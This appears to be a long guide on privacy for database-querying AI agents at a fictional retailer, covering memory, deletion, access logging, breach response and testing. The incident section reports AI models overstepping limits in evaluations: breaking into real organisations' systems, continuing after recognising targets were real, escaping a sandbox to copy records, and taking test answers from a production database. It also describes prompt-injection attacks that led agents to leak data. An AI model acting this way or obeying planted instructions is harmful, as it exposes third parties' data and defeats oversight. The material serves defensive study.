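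The trial with a real agent consisted of only nine requests to Northwind, an old Microsoft sample database about a fictional company. The agent ran five new queries, reused four stored results and leaked nothing. But even if every request had an 18.8% chance of a leak, as in the first simulation without protection, nine in a row would produce no leaks about 15% of the time. Sangaraju and Vissa call the trial a feasibility demonstration, which is fair.

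The retailer's own `refund_totals` view would cause trouble for this system, because a program that reads the agent's SQL can get the view's name but not the customers' countries behind it, unless someone supplies the view's definition. Sangaraju and Vissa write that such gaps lead only to unnecessary blocking, because the system treats a result as sensitive when it can't trace it. That seems too optimistic, since a query on a view can look traceable. The retailer would have to treat any source not on a list of known tables as sensitive. The system also misses a derived value, such as a risk score based on income, if nobody has recorded its source.

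### Whether an agent without memory reads more

Forgetting can be bad for privacy, because an agent that remembers nothing has to fetch the same records again. In the simulations, about 96 of every 100 requests needed no new query when agents used ordinary shared memory. With lineage checks, that fell to about 82, so the checks added 13 or 14 queries. An agent with no memory would have needed a query for all 100 requests.

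But the number of queries is a poor measure of how much personal data an agent reads. The refund investigation brought 87 values into the context, including 20 from a sample that the agent needed only because it did not yet know what to look for. If the fault returns next month, the agent can use its saved note, which needs no customer data, to start with the counts by provider and the test for a 30-minute gap. If the results are the same size as before, it will read 11 values, all of them totals.

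Storing a fact about a customer also doesn't prevent it from being sent to the model provider again, because the provider receives any loaded memory with the rest of the context. A new query at least returns current data under current permissions.

The argument for storing a summary is strongest in long-running cases about one person. A support agent that rereads three years of call notes at every contact sees much more than one that reads a two-line case summary. The purpose therefore calls for a stored fact, and the summary belongs in the customer's record with a deletion date. For totals that many people request, a short-lived cache is fine as long as it respects each person's rights.

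### Erasing a fact and its copies

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when the organisation no longer needs it for the purpose it was collected for. The right has exceptions. The retailer may have to keep a record of Mary Keane's refund for tax reasons, but that gives it no reason to keep an agent's note about her hospital stay, or a summary that paraphrases the note.

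Memory systems handle requests to forget poorly. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, they usually forget by ranking older notes lower, so a relevant query can still retrieve them. Systems that do delete a note often keep the summaries based on it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a claim can therefore remain in a user's profile after the conversation it came from is deleted.

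Ameur and colleagues deleted the messages containing their 71 secrets, then played an attacker who had all the files and the current encryption keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets from summaries, deleted rows that the database had not yet overwritten, and the numerical index used for searching. Giving each message its own key and destroying that key only reduced the number to 67, because the summaries had separate keys. The researchers also found that mem0, a widely used open-source memory program, writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

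Their solution makes the key of each note depend on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the note. Destroying the key of one message makes every note based on it unreadable, including copies in backups, and the attacker recovered none of the secrets. The drawback is that many harmless notes go too. If people delete a share p of all messages, and each note draws on f messages, then roughly:

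```
share of notes lost = 1 − (1 − p)^f
```

If 1% of messages are deleted, about 4% of notes based on four messages are lost, compared with 63% of notes based on 100. In the experiment, 3.8% of notes on four messages were lost, as were 73.0% of notes on whole sessions and earlier summaries. Having the model rewrite the lost notes from the remaining messages restored the quality of its answers. The retailer can use the same idea without the encryption by storing with each note a list of every record that was in context when the note was written. It then deletes all notes that list the customer's record and rebuilds them without it. Guessing which records mattered is less safe. When the system linked each note only to the three most similar sources, the subject of 13 secrets remained readable.

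Users of consumer products have to trust that the delete button works. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked for the details again. ChatGPT still gave the correct detail in 17.8% of answers, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. The researchers had chosen unusual details, but an assistant can guess something like a relationship status, so the lowest rates may only reflect guesses.

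Tracking copies of a fact does not help when other records reveal it independently. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) placed 456 secrets in long invented conversations and gave each secret about eight other messages that together revealed it. One secret is that a company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. The contract names the firm, a filing names its owner, and a dinner booking shows that she is married to the finance chief.

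After the researchers deleted the message that stated each secret, a model given the remaining clues could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and model. They then had the system search for related messages and let a model delete ten of the twenty it found. This left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable, although deleting five or fewer of the right messages would always have been enough. The search looked for text that resembled the request, so it could miss a clue such as a dinner booking when the request was about a contract. Widening the search to sixty messages lowered the share of recoverable secrets by 12 to 24 percentage points in the systems they tried.

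The test is severe because the researchers created a trail of clues to every secret and gave the model all the clues that remained. The retailer also has to keep some order histories, even if someone might infer a hospital stay from them. It can leave those histories in the database, behind permissions, and keep them out of the agent's memory.

In the same experiments, the assistants' own searches often missed clues that were still stored, so an assistant could fail to answer even though the secret was recoverable. To check a deletion, the retailer should therefore search the stored notes, files and caches for the customer's number, and for names and places connected with her, rather than rely on asking the agent whether it remembers her.

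## Logging what the agent did without copying the data

A customer's details may remain in the retailer's technical logs after it has removed them from memory, files and caches. The retailer still needs logs to find out what happened if Mary Keane asks when it consulted her records, or if an employee uses the agent to look up an ex-partner. But developers often save full traces, with every prompt, query and result, because these make faults easier to find. A full trace is a second copy of whatever the agent read. It usually lacks the column grants and row rules that protect the original, so anyone who can open the monitoring tool may be able to read it.

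El Yagoubi and colleagues list logs as one of the channels through which agents leak data, but they exclude logs from their leak rates. Including them could only have raised the total.

A better arrangement is to keep a short access log of every step and to save full traces only for a specific need.

### One step, logged in two ways

Suppose that on 30 September the agent reads that month's call notes for the 14 customers whose double refunds it can't explain. An access log and a full trace might record the step like this:

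| Field | Access log | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 September 2026, 16:42, run 412, step 9 | The same |
| Who asked | User 218 | The manager's name and the conversation so far |
| Purpose | Refund fault, approved request 77 | The agent's explanation of why it wants the notes |
| Query | `SELECT note_id, note_text FROM notes WHERE customer_id IN (…) AND written_at >= …` | The same, with 14 customer numbers and a date |
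| Columns | Returned: `note_id`, `note_text`. Filtered on: `customer_id`, `written_at` | No separate field |
| Result | 17 rows | The text of 17 notes, including Mary Keane's hospital stay and her daughter's name |
| Records | 14 customer numbers, in a restricted table | Scattered through the text |
| Sent to | Model provider | No separate field |
| Outcome | Completed | Completed, with the model's reasoning about each customer |

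The trace usually contains the notes more than once. Because the program resends the context at each step, notes that arrive at step 9 of a 20-step run also appear in the prompts of the 11 later steps. A trace that stores every prompt holds 12 copies, not counting anything the model repeated.

The program that runs the agent should write the access log, since the agent's own account could be incomplete. The agent should not be able to change the log. The program should create each entry before it runs the query and add the outcome afterwards. Otherwise, a crash could leave a query with no record.

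The log needs customer numbers when the model receives rows about individuals, but not when it receives only a count of refunds by provider. Without customer numbers, the retailer couldn't tell Mary Keane that the agent had read her notes. An investigator can also use them to reopen the notes in the database, under the investigator's own access rights.

Record numbers are personal data too, so they belong in a table that few people can open. A number can also reveal a lot if it appears next to a sensitive label. When the agent sends its notice about customer note 5127, the access log should record that it sent a notice but leave out the category "possible risk to life".

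### Personal data in queries and error messages

Before the program logs a query, it should replace names, birth dates and all other constants with placeholders, just as it does for queries saved to memory. PostgreSQL's `pg_stat_statements` extension does the same for its own statistics. The program should also delete comments, because a model may well write "check Mary Keane's refund" above its SQL. It should treat the arguments of other tools the same way.

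Error messages are easier to forget. If the agent tries to convert the retailer's `reference` column, which contains a few passport numbers, to a numeric type, the database may reply:

```
ERROR: invalid input syntax for type bigint: "PA1234567"
```

That puts a passport number in the log. The error code alone, here `22P02`, shows that some text had the wrong form. By default, PostgreSQL also copies the failed statement, including its constants, into its own server log, so the retailer has to restrict access to that log too.

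Placeholders can hide misuse when a search finds nobody. If an employee asks the agent whether an ex-partner is a customer and there is no match, the access log contains neither a name nor a customer number. To notice repeated searches for the same person, the retailer needs to log a value that is the same each time that name is searched, and developers often choose a hash.

### Why a plain hash can be reversed

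A hash function turns text into a random-looking string of characters, and the same text always produces the same string. There is no practical way to calculate the original text from the string, but anyone can hash guesses until a result matches.

In 2012, Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), illustrated this with Social Security numbers. There are only a billion possible numbers, so a laptop could hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. An analyst could also save the results as an index and then look up any hash instantly. In 2024, FTC staff wrote that faster computers had cut the hashing time to seconds.

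Names are even easier to recover from a hash, because fewer than 400,000 surnames are in use in Australia, according to *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018). Its authors demonstrated the attack at a seminar by searching a directory of Australian names for the one that matched a volunteer's hash.

The same is true of phone numbers. Figures in *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020) imply that a single gaming graphics card can compute 5.7 billion hashes a second with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Irish mobile numbers have ten digits and begin with 08, so there are at most 100 million of them, and the card could try them all in about 0.02 seconds.

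An attacker can identify a hashed email address without listing every possible address, as long as their list includes the right one. The FTC alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp sent hashed email addresses to Facebook knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned from them who was seeking counselling. At the retailer, anyone with the marketing list could hash its addresses and compare the results with the log. Hashing the customer numbers wouldn't protect them either, because there are only 60,000 to try.

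The remedy is to combine the value with a long random secret before hashing it. For a 256-bit secret, *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* estimates that a million of those cards would need about 6 × 10^53 years to try every possibility. Storing the secret with the log removes this protection, because anyone who has both can guess names again.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) takes a similar position in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025). According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, cryptographic methods need a secret that is hard to guess, and a well-protected lookup table is an alternative. A keyed hash, like any stand-in that stays the same for each person, is still personal data for the retailer and links all the entries about that person. For most entries, a customer number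 in a restricted table is simpler, and the retailer can reserve keyed hashes for searches that find nobody.

### What tracing tools record by default

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for language models and agents. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, tracing libraries should not capture instructions, prompts or replies unless the developer turns this on. Tool arguments and results are also optional. The remaining data includes the model and tool names, the token count and the type of error, such as `timeout`.

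These defaults are sensible, but they omit the purpose, row count and customer numbers that an access log needs, so the retailer has to add those fields itself.

It also has to check what its own software captures. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an earlier version of the conventions, allowed libraries to capture prompts and replies as long as users could turn this off. The newer conventions tell existing libraries not to switch versions by default, so an updated library may still follow the earlier version. As of August 2026, the conventions were still in development and support varied by programming language, according to TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*.

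Some frameworks use their own field names. A developer posting as zxzinn (2025) pointed out in *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support* that Vercel's AI toolkit stored prompts in `ai.prompt.messages` instead of the standard `gen_ai.input.messages`. A filter that removes only the standard field would let those prompts through. The quickest check is to run the agent on an invented customer with an unusual name and search every log for that name.

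### When a customer asks who read their records

A company that can't tell which records its agent read will have trouble showing that the agent read only what it needed, even though the GDPR's security and accountability principles don't list what a log must contain.

People can also ask for some of this information. In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of J.M., who had been both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank. J.M. learned that colleagues had consulted his customer data several times in late 2013. In 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had done so, when and why. The bank refused to name the employees but explained that its auditors had been checking for a conflict of interest, because someone with his surname owed money to a client he advised.

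The court held that J.M. was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations. He could have the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and the bank would have to take the employees' rights into account. The court also treated the logs as records that help a company demonstrate compliance and that the company must show the regulator on request.

The judgment doesn't mention AI agents, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily. If Mary Keane asks, the retailer could reply:

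> On 30 September 2026, an automated agent read your call notes from that month to find out why some refunds went out twice. The company that runs the language model also received the notes.

The reply leaves out the manager's name because the court ruled that employees acting on the company's instructions are not recipients of the data. It includes the model provider because people have a right to know the recipients of their data, and an outside provider fits the GDPR's definition of one. The access log therefore needs a "sent to" field.

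It is less clear what the retailer owes a customer whose record only contributed to a total. The bank's staff had consulted one man's data, whereas a count of Irish customers uses 4,000 records without showing the model any of them. Saving 4,000 customer numbers for every count would create a lot of new personal data to document a small intrusion. Describing such statistics in general terms seems more proportionate, although the court hasn't settled the point.

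### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds logging duties for high-risk systems. An agent that screens job applicants or evaluates employees' performance would probably count as high-risk, but one that investigates refund faults is unlikely to.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Only certain biometric systems have a detailed list of what their logs must contain, including the input data behind each match. For other systems, the article doesn't require logs to include complete prompts or results. An access log could therefore meet much of the requirement, though a hiring agent's log would also need to show what the agent recommended for each applicant.

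Companies that use a high-risk system must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for companies that provide such systems. Both minimums apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

None of this applies yet. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

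| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems related to regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use on the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission may also limit some duties for product-related systems where product law gives equivalent protection. It may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19, but not the six-month rule in Article 26.

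A full trace of a high-risk agent is arguably an automatically generated log, so a company that saves one might have to keep it for six months even if the GDPR's storage limitation principle calls for deleting it after a week. The exception for data protection law may resolve this conflict, but it is easier not to create the trace.

### What to do with full traces

An access log can't explain every fault. If an agent reads 17 notes and then tries to email a stranger, the log shows both steps but not which note contained the planted command. An investigator can reread the notes if no one has changed them, but running the model again may produce a different result. Developers therefore have a fair case for keeping some traces, and they can limit the risk in several ways.

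Storing the content separately lets the retailer give fewer people access to it than to ordinary technical logs. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems that handle sensitive data, with the main trace containing only a reference to the stored content. However, separate storage doesn't reduce how much data the retailer keeps.

Most faults come to light quickly, so the retailer could delete traces after seven days. It also needs a way to exempt particular traces from deletion. Robinson (2026), who publishes on electronic evidence, notes that agent logs may fall under a duty to preserve evidence when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Robinson advises companies to settle retention periods, ownership and preservation procedures before anyone asks for the logs.

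Sampling means keeping only a random share of traces. It works for common faults and badly for rare ones. If the retailer keeps 1% of traces and the agent misbehaves in five runs, the chance of having even one of the five is:

```
1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9%
```

Operators should therefore never sample the access log, and sampling may also save less than it appears to. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, libraries that can upload content to a separate store should call the upload program whether or not they sample the trace. A retailer that keeps 1% of its traces could still upload the prompts from all of them.

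Sealed access suits investigations. The program encrypts each trace as it writes it, and two people, for example the head of security and the data protection officer, must approve opening one. The system logs who opened it and why. If each day's traces have their own key, the retailer can erase them by destroying that key, as it does with encrypted memory notes.

The retailer could reasonably start by developing the refund agent with full traces on invented records and turning tracing off for live records. If live faults prove too hard to diagnose, it can keep sealed traces for seven days, and keep longer only those that someone needs for an investigation. It can keep the access log longer, perhaps for a year, because customers may ask about it much later, as J.M. did more than four years after the bank consulted his data.

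### Alarms that work without stored values

Many signs of misuse show up in what the agent reads and how often, without the contents:

| Alarm | Fields it needs | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 rows in one investigation | Row count, run | Reading all 312 double refunds |
| A table outside the task's scope | Tables, purpose | Opening the payroll to explain a refund |
| Notes read without an approved request | Columns, purpose | Reading call notes out of convenience |
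| Many queries of the same form | Query with placeholders | Narrowing down a birth date by halving the range |
| Many refused queries | Outcome | Trying one forbidden column after another |
| One customer in many unrelated tasks | User, customer numbers | An employee following an ex-partner |

The limits should depend on the type of task. Correcting 312 refunds has to touch 312 records, so an alarm set at 100 would go off every time, and staff would learn to ignore it.

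A limit for each task also misses slow copying. Someone who reads 100 customers' records per task could read all 60,000 in 600 tasks, or 30 days at 20 tasks a day, without setting off the first alarm. The retailer should also count how many different customers each user's tasks cover in a month.

The court in *Pankki S* observed that logs show how often and how intensively someone consulted a person's data, which helps that person check whether the stated purpose was the real one. The retailer can make the same check. If a user's refund investigations involve opening one customer's notes every Friday evening, the retailer has some reason to doubt the purpose recorded in the log.

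These alarms miss anything that looks normal in the logs. If an agent reads one permitted note and copies it into a ticket, for example, the row count and list of tables will be ordinary. Checks on outgoing text have to catch that, and they can run before the message is sent and record only the result of the check.

Someone also has to respond to the alarms. Robinson reports that two organisations did not notice when AI agents entered their systems during security tests, and warns that the evidence may sit in logs nobody is reviewing. The retailer should name someone to receive each alarm other than the manager whose queries set it off.

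## When an agent has read or leaked records it should not have

An alarm helps only if the person who receives it knows what to do next. The retailer can prepare by looking at cases from 2025 and 2026 in which agents read records they had no right to see. Most of these happened while researchers were testing agents, sometimes without the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would do the same. The sample is also skewed because it leaves out cases that nobody noticed.

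### An agent that carried on

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises where a model must break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. In some of these exercises, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models then broke into the systems of three real organisations.

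In the most serious incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took passwords and access keys, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it did not stop the attack in any of them. In two runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

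A newer research model broke into another company's application during a different exercise. It then found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Stopping was the right reaction, though it came after the break-in. Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

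A third model, Claude Mythos 5, reasoned early on that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment issues. The retailer's rule for stopping an agent should therefore use conditions that a program can check, such as a table outside the scope, an unfamiliar server or a login that nobody issued for the task, rather than the agent's own view of whether the task covers a record.

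### Who noticed, and how late

An alert of 15 October 2026 in CERT-In's *Advisories*, the bulletins of India's computer emergency response team, describes several cases in which agents under evaluation read Indian organisations' business records, including personal data. The agents got in with credentials that the organisations had left exposed in configuration files and public code repositories, or through cloud roles with overly broad rights. None of the organisations noticed, perhaps partly because an agent that logs in with a valid credential looks much like an ordinary user. The cases came to light only because the AI companies reviewed their own records and disclosed what they found.

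WorkOS, a company that sells login software, noticed an intruder only after it had finished copying records. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an agent escaped from the isolated environment where a security researcher was testing it. It found an internal sales tool that was open to the internet and accepted a weak credential meant for developers' own computers. It first gained access on 25 October. On 30 October it copied records in bulk, including names, phone numbers and summaries of sales calls. Later that day, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system.

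The tool also had no cap on the number of requests in a given time (a rate limit). A cap would have slowed the copying and might have given the employee time to interrupt it.

Some organisations do better. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and took the answers to it from a production database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Robinson points out that Hugging Face detected the breach itself and began containing it before OpenAI disclosed it.

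A search can miss incidents even when the logs are complete. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. If the retailer's agent misbehaves once, the retailer should check all of the agent's runs, including those where it expects to find nothing.

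### When a record contains instructions

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart. In 2025, the company General Analysis demonstrated this on Supabase, a database service. In the demonstration, a developer asks an AI coding agent to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains an attacker's instructions to the agent. The agent follows them, reads private data from the database and writes it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, explains that the agent used a service account that bypasses row-level security, the rules that limit which rows an account can read.

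Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) stresses that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings and using classifiers to spot dangerous text, which reduced the risk but didn't remove it. It now advises against connecting agents directly to production data except under "extremely strict controls". The retailer's agent has to look at live refunds to find out what went wrong with them, and the account that can read only five columns of one table could reasonably qualify as such a control.

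Willison describes the danger as a combination of private data, text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. The retailer can often remove one of the three. For example, it can give the agent that reads call notes no mail tool and leave writing to customers to a program that can't read the notes.

Text planted in an agent's data can make it leak personal details it has already read. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens at a fictional bank in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. While an agent carried out a customer's request, the data contained planted text with instructions to email some of that customer's details to a stranger. Over 16 tasks and four versions of the planted text, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time for most models and 40% for Llama 4. In a wider set of 48 tasks, GPT-4o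 leaked data in about 15% of attacks.

The result depended heavily on the request in the text. When the request was only for details other than the password, such as the account balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of tasks. When it was for the password alone, every model except Llama 4 refused every time. Password leaks were more common when the request was for the password and one other detail. GPT-3.5 then disclosed the password in 3 of 16 tasks and Llama 4 in 2, while the other models withheld it even if they disclosed the other detail. As with ordinary oversharing, the models were less likely to disclose what looks like a secret than other personal details.

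These models are now old, and the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Even a low rate is a problem if an attacker can keep trying, though. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is:

```
1 − 0.85^10 = 80%
```

Attempts against the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure could be lower.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested defences on GPT-4o. Repeating the user's request after each tool result stopped every attack in the 16 original tasks but was much less effective in the wider set. A detector that halted the agent when it found suspicious text stopped nearly all attacks in both sets, but in the wider set it also prevented much of the ordinary work. Limiting the agent to the tools its task needs brought the attacks' success rate close to zero in both sets, though the agent completed fewer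 tasks. This protects a refund investigation well, because that task needs no mail tool, but it would help less when the task is answering emails.

### What to do in the first hours

Suppose the retailer has ignored this and given an ordinary mail tool to the agent that reads call notes. At 17:00 on Friday 16 October, an alarm goes off. A planted instruction in a complaint has led the agent to send 14 customers' names, addresses and call notes to an unknown outside address. The response has seven steps, and the agent should take part in only some of them:

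| Step | The agent and the program around it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the run and cancel waiting tool calls | Decide whether to stop other agents |
| Open and copy nothing more | Send no further queries, even to measure the damage | Count the affected records from the access log |
| Tell the responsible person | Send the run number, tables, columns, row count and recipients | Take charge, including at night and at weekends |
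| Contain the copies | Suspend the agent's login and lock the run's files and memory notes | Replace exposed credentials and ask recipients to delete the data |
| Keep evidence | Protect the logs from deletion | Decide what to keep and who may open it |
| Assess the harm | Nothing | Judge what could happen to each person |
| Notify | Nothing | Inform the regulator and the customers |

In this case, the program should do the agent's part, because the planted text is still in the agent's context, and the agent may obey it again or give a wrong account of what happened. Any later work should start in a new context that does not include the complaint.

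An agent that nobody has manipulated can report its own mistake. Suppose a developer has set up a view incorrectly, and a query about who enters refunds also returns employees' salaries and sick leave. The agent can stop and write:

> Run 431 stopped at step 6. The view `refund_staff` returned salary and sick-leave columns that request 82 does not cover. The 40 rows are in my context, and the model provider will have received them with this step. I have sent no other messages and saved no files since.

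The notice contains no salaries, so it can go to the person on duty without spreading them further. If the agent ran another query to see how many employees the view exposes, it would read more of the data it has just reported as exposed.

An agent that has emailed records to a stranger shouldn't try to fix the leak itself. Deleting the sent email would remove the best evidence of what it contained, and writing to the stranger could confirm that the address works. The company can authorise a few containment steps in advance, such as suspending the agent's own login, because they are easy to undo.

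The route into the data stays open after a run ends. CERT-In observed agents reusing the same exposed credential in separate operations. In a criminal campaign the agency also investigated, attackers returned within days, on a larger scale, to victims that had fixed only some of their weaknesses. WorkOS took its tool off the public internet the day it noticed the queries. By the next day it had also replaced or revoked the credentials of connected services and restricted access to all its internally developed tools.

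### Deleting copies without destroying evidence

Deleting copies helps contain a leak, but investigators need some record of what the copies contained. The retailer may never learn which customers' notes the stranger received if it immediately deletes the email, the trace and the complaint. However, if it keeps everything, the notes may end up in ten investigators' inboxes.

A November 2026 incident, which no agent caused, illustrates the risk of deleting data before investigating. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) recounts that Fireworks, a company that ran AI models for the software maker Notion, reported on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. As a precaution, Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have reached real customer data. Notion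 then identified the affected customers from a dataset that Fireworks gave it on 8 November. Deleting the data may have been sensible protection, but the investigation could have been much harder without Fireworks' copy.

The retailer can usually satisfy both needs by keeping a description of the leak and a single copy of the leaked text. Investigators can work from the description, which consists of the access log, the time, the recipient's address, the customer numbers and the names of the fields. The retailer puts the copy in sealed storage under the two-person rule for traces, then deletes all other copies. Nobody should paste the notes into an incident ticket or take screenshots of them.

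A recipient can also supply evidence before deleting the data. The researcher whose agent entered the WorkOS tool provided request details, timestamps and other traces, which WorkOS and an independent forensics firm compared with the company's logs. The researcher also said they had deleted the data and shared it with nobody. An outside company can rarely verify such a statement completely, so the retailer should record it as an assurance from the recipient.

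If a lawsuit is likely, the company may have to keep more. Robinson explains that under US federal rules a court can act if a company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence and nobody can restore or replace it. The most serious sanctions require an intent to deprive the other side of the evidence. A dated decision to keep one sealed copy and delete the rest, with the reasons, would help show that the company had no such intent. In the EU, storage limitation also applies to evidence, so the sealed copy needs a review date.

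### When it counts as a personal data breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. It does not require a criminal, an outsider or a human reader. For the retailer, the rules might work out like this:

| What the agent does | Personal data breach? | Report to the regulator? |
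|---|---|---|
| Reads birth dates that its login allows but its task does not need | Probably not, though it violates data minimisation | Usually no |
| Reads 40 employees' salaries and sick leave through a faulty view | Probably yes | Perhaps not, if the data went only to the contracted model provider and the copies are gone |
| Puts one customer's hospital stay in a ticket that 200 employees can open | Yes | Probably yes |
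| Emails 14 customers' addresses and call notes to a stranger | Yes | Yes |

The birth dates are the most debatable case. Everyone involved had permission to handle the data, so it is hard to say whose access was unauthorised. But a regulator could argue that giving an agent a login with far more rights than it needs is itself a security failure. The retailer should record such cases and correct the permissions even if it doesn't report them.

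A company has to report a breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A list of 312 refund IDs sent to the wrong supplier may harm nobody, while one sentence about a hospital stay can do lasting damage if a colleague recognises the customer. The person assessing the harm should consider what the data reveals, who received it, what the recipient could do with it and whether anyone can still prevent that. The risk is lower if the recipient seems harmless, but there is still some risk.

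### The 72-hour deadline

Under Article 33, the company must report without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. Weekends count, so the retailer that learned of the email at 17:00 on Friday has until 17:00 on Monday. If it reports later, it has to explain why.

The GDPR doesn't define awareness or specify whether an agent's own notice counts. It is safest to start the clock when the notice arrives, even if nobody reads it until later. For WorkOS, a clock based on awareness would have started on 30 October, when the company noticed the queries, rather than at the first access five days earlier.

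Companies sometimes learn of a breach from outsiders. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing until then. For a company under the GDPR, the deadline for reporting a breach could start to run when such a message arrives, so it needs a published security contact and someone who reads the messages. A model provider or other processor that discovers a breach must also tell the company without undue delay.

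The first report should describe the breach, the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records, the likely consequences and the measures taken, and name a contact. The company can leave out details it does not yet have and send them later. First reports are "very high-level of necessity", according to a lawyer's comment published by White & Case (2026). For the 14 customers, the retailer could therefore report the breach on Saturday and add on Tuesday what it has learned about the recipient. If it decides no report is necessary, it must still document the breach, its effects and its response.

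The rules may soon become looser. The European Commission has proposed a 96-hour deadline and would require reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). The proposal also includes a common reporting template, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. It is part of the same package as the amendments on pseudonymisation and was not yet law when the member states agreed their position in October, so companies should still plan for 72 hours.

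High risk already matters under Article 34, because a company must then tell the people affected directly and without undue delay. It need not do so if encryption makes the data unreadable to the recipient, or if later measures mean that the high risk is no longer likely. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, it has to make a public announcement or something equally effective. With only 14 customers, the retailer can write to each of them:

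> On 16 October, an automated agent sent your name, address and notes from your calls with us to an email address outside the company. The notes include information about your health. Someone could use these details to pretend to be us, so please do not give bank details to anyone who contacts you about a refund. We have shut down the agent's access and asked the recipient to delete the email. Our data protection officer can tell you exactly what the notes said.

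The letter names the kind of information without repeating the details, in case someone else in the household opens it. Before each letter goes out, an employee should check it against the sealed copy, because only some of the 14 customers had notes about their health.

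## Testing an agent before and after release

The retailer could have found the leak to the stranger before it affected 14 customers. If it had planted the same complaint in a database of invented people and let the agent work there, the email would have gone to a test mailbox. A team can also use a test like this to measure how often the agent reads, repeats or stores more than it should, if the team knows in advance what each task requires.

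### Fill a copy of the database with markers

The test copy of the database has the same tables, columns and access rules as the live one, but the team invents every customer in it. Each sensitive field holds a unique value, called a marker, and a separate list records which customer and column each marker belongs to. If a marker turns up in a ticket, a text search will find it and the list will show whose data it is.

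El Yagoubi and colleagues planted three kinds of value, which the retailer can adapt:

| Kind of value | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique word or code | The surname Tarnobrick | Exact search |
| Realistic number | A card number that passes the usual checksum | Exact search, with and without spaces |
| Fact in a sentence | "Staying with her sister in Ballykerrin after a hip operation" | Search for the invented village, then a reader for paraphrases |

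Markers should look ordinary, because a model that reads about a customer called `CANARY_0417` may guess that it is being tested. A century has about 36,500 dates, which is enough to give each of the 2,000 invented customers a different birth date, but too few for all 60,000 of the retailer's customers. The invented customers' email addresses should all lead to a mailbox that the retailer controls.

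### Write tasks that have a narrow solution

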